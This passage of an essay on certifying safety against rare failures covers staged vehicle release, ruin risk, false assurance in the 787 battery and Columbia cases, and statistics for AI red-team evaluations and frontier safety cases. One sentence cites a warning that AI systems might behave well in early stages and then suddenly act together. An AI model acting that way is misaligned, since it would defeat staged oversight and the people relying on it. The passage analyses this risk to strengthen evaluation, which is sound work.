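| 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 hours | 30 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 1 in 33,000 hours | 27 |
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 999,000 | 1 in 333,000 hours | 27 |
| 10,000 | 9 million | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million hours | 3, if the fleet stops growing |

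A perfect record in one stage therefore can't rule out nearly 30 crashes in the next. Doubling the fleet each time would reduce that number of crashes to about three, but the fleet would need ten increases instead of three to reach 10,000 vehicles.

The maker can avoid most of these crashes by withdrawing the fleet after the first one. With 1,000 vehicles and a crash every 33,000 hours of driving, withdrawing within a day would allow about 0.3 further crashes on average, while waiting a month would allow nine. This also depends on someone being willing to act. Waymo stopped its freeway rides after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes, but the 737 MAX stayed in service after its first crash. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep reviewing a safety case and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates the case. Setting the conditions for withdrawal before release would make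 it harder to dispute them later.

Staged release is much less useful against the rarest faults. A fault that causes one crash in 10 million hours has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the first stage, 0.9% in the second, 9% in the third and 59% in the fourth. It is therefore most likely to appear when the fleet is largest. That may be tolerable if the first failure injures one person, but not if it kills thousands.

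Withdrawal can also come too late. A faulty update could reach 10,000 vehicles within minutes, and a developer that publishes an AI model's weights can't recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI systems might behave well in early stages and then suddenly act together, without small failures becoming more common first.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, want developers to deliberately expose AI systems to rare events throughout their use, so that the systems improve with each one. Developers would do this in simulation or on a small scale, where they can recover from failures. This could reduce the number of unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't cover harms that appear only at full scale. Jin and Lee claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems, but their theorem shows only that someone can construct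 a mistaken model of the world that leads to catastrophe, not that every real system has such a model.

### Refusing exposure to ruin

Taleb argues that people shouldn't accept some risks of *ruin*, a loss from which no recovery is possible, however small their estimated probability. For example, a player might have a 99% chance of doubling their money in each round of a game and a 1% chance of losing it all. Their expected winnings almost double every round, but their chance of having any money left after 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin is in a similar position. Taleb's rule is most appealing when nobody can estimate the risk well, because it doesn't require a precise estimate. He reserves it for harms that can spread widely and can't be reversed, so it wouldn't prevent a city from licensing driverless taxis.

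The main objection to a rule against any exposure to ruin is that doing without a system can also lead to ruin. Suppose an AI system that designs vaccines adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a global catastrophe but reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The total yearly risk is 2 in 10,000 with the system and 3 in 10,000 without it. The rule forbids both choices, so someone still has to compare the estimates.

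A defender of precaution can reply that the two estimates aren't equally reliable. Humanity has survived natural pandemics for a very long time, which limits how high their extinction risk can plausibly be, whereas a new technology has no such record. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the new system when the alternative is a familiar natural risk, but a weaker one when the alternative is also new, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

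### Why people accept blind certificates

People often draw more comfort from safety work than it justifies. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls an activity *probatively blind* if it creates "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". Black swan blindness depends only on the test procedure, while probative blindness also depends on how confident the activity makes people. A campaign of 10,000 trips is probatively blind only if it leaves people reassured about a one-in-a-million fault.

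The Boeing 787's batteries are one example. In 2006 the battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. GS Yuasa had used a development version of the battery and run the test below the maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the battery subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing relied on Thales's analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the result and did not find the problem.

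The assessed rate of battery cells venting smoke was below one per ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the fleet's first 52,000 hours. At the assessed rate, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been less than 1 in 190,000. Each review had added confidence, but they all relied on the same nail test.

NASA made a different mistake before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A report for the previous shuttle mission put the chance of foam breaking off a particular part of the fuel tank at 1%. The calculation left out several known foam losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review put the chance at about 10%. On *Columbia*'s last flight, foam from that part hit the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

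Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that produce probative blindness. They include a strong prior belief that the system is safe, more concern with compliance than with safety, a lack of time or money to fix problems, and a tendency to count an analysis as successful when it finds nothing. These conditions could easily arise in certification. A maker that wants to sell a vehicle and a regulator that wants a clear answer may both be satisfied with a test that was unlikely to find the fault. But Rae and Alexander studied only four well-documented disasters and didn't compare them with projects that went well. They believe the same conditions are common in organisations that have had no accident, so the presence of these conditions isn't enough to show that a certificate rests on uninformative tests.

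### What a certificate should disclose

A certificate should state what the tests could have detected as well as what they found. For the driverless vehicle, an adequate disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Smallest detectable probability | 3 in 10,000 trips; a rarer fault had more than a 5% chance of causing no failure in the tests |
| Severity scale | All crashes counted alike, so the certificate gives no limit on expected loss |
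| Conditions covered | One software version on surface streets in two cities, without snow, floods or roadworks |
| Search | 5,000 adaptive runs without a failure; the same search found 14 of 20 planted faults, or at least 49% of similar faults at 95% confidence |
| Earlier attempts | Two previous versions failed |
| Evidence about rarer events | A simple braking monitor and a staged release, with no measured probability |

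The first figure is correct only if the maker recognises every failure. If it can identify only half of them from its logs, the smallest detectable probability doubles to 6 in 10,000.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes a similar form for *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, uses AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, as an example. If none of the prompts produces a harmful reply, the zero-failure bound is about one in 174.

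Kaur also asks testers to report how often their method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous and how often it succeeds against an acceptable one. The first rate serves the same purpose as planted faults. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Readers given only the 90% figure could not tell these two cases apart. Kaur adds that a campaign of 100 prompts counts as one trial if each prompt depends on the previous replies.

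In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adds that developers who claim a model resists attacks typically withhold the attack prompts and the scoring rules. Developers have good reason to keep successful attacks secret, but they could publish a detection rate without revealing the prompts.

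### Safety cases for frontier AI

High confidence in a safety case for frontier AI is difficult to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model can't help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven components of that part have to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, and the full argument has more components.

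Even 95% confidence in a safety argument may leave a large risk under Ord and colleagues' formula. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% when the argument is right, the example threshold used by Clymer and colleagues, and 10% when it is wrong, the total risk is about 0.6%, six times the threshold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, though this again depends on how independent the arguments are. They also used language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the coding experiment is a reason to suspect that different models share errors.

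Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the research on these safety cases for relying mostly on tests of the finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want safety cases to begin with the design and continue through use. For example, a developer could change a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons, and include that decision in the safety case. This would add evidence that tests can't provide. But AI developers can't trace a model's behaviour to a requirement as aircraft engineers can trace a line of code, and AI models change far faster than aircraft.

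The two research communities also disagree about *risk cases*, which are arguments that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing one alongside every safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected the method. Rae and Alexander are more sympathetic to the idea behind it. They discuss the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The people who prepared its safety case already believed it was safe. The official review of the crash recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and Rae and Alexander agree that the stated purpose affects what analysts find. A separate risk case would give at least one group of reviewers a reason to look for problems, but they would still need tests or design evidence that could reveal them.
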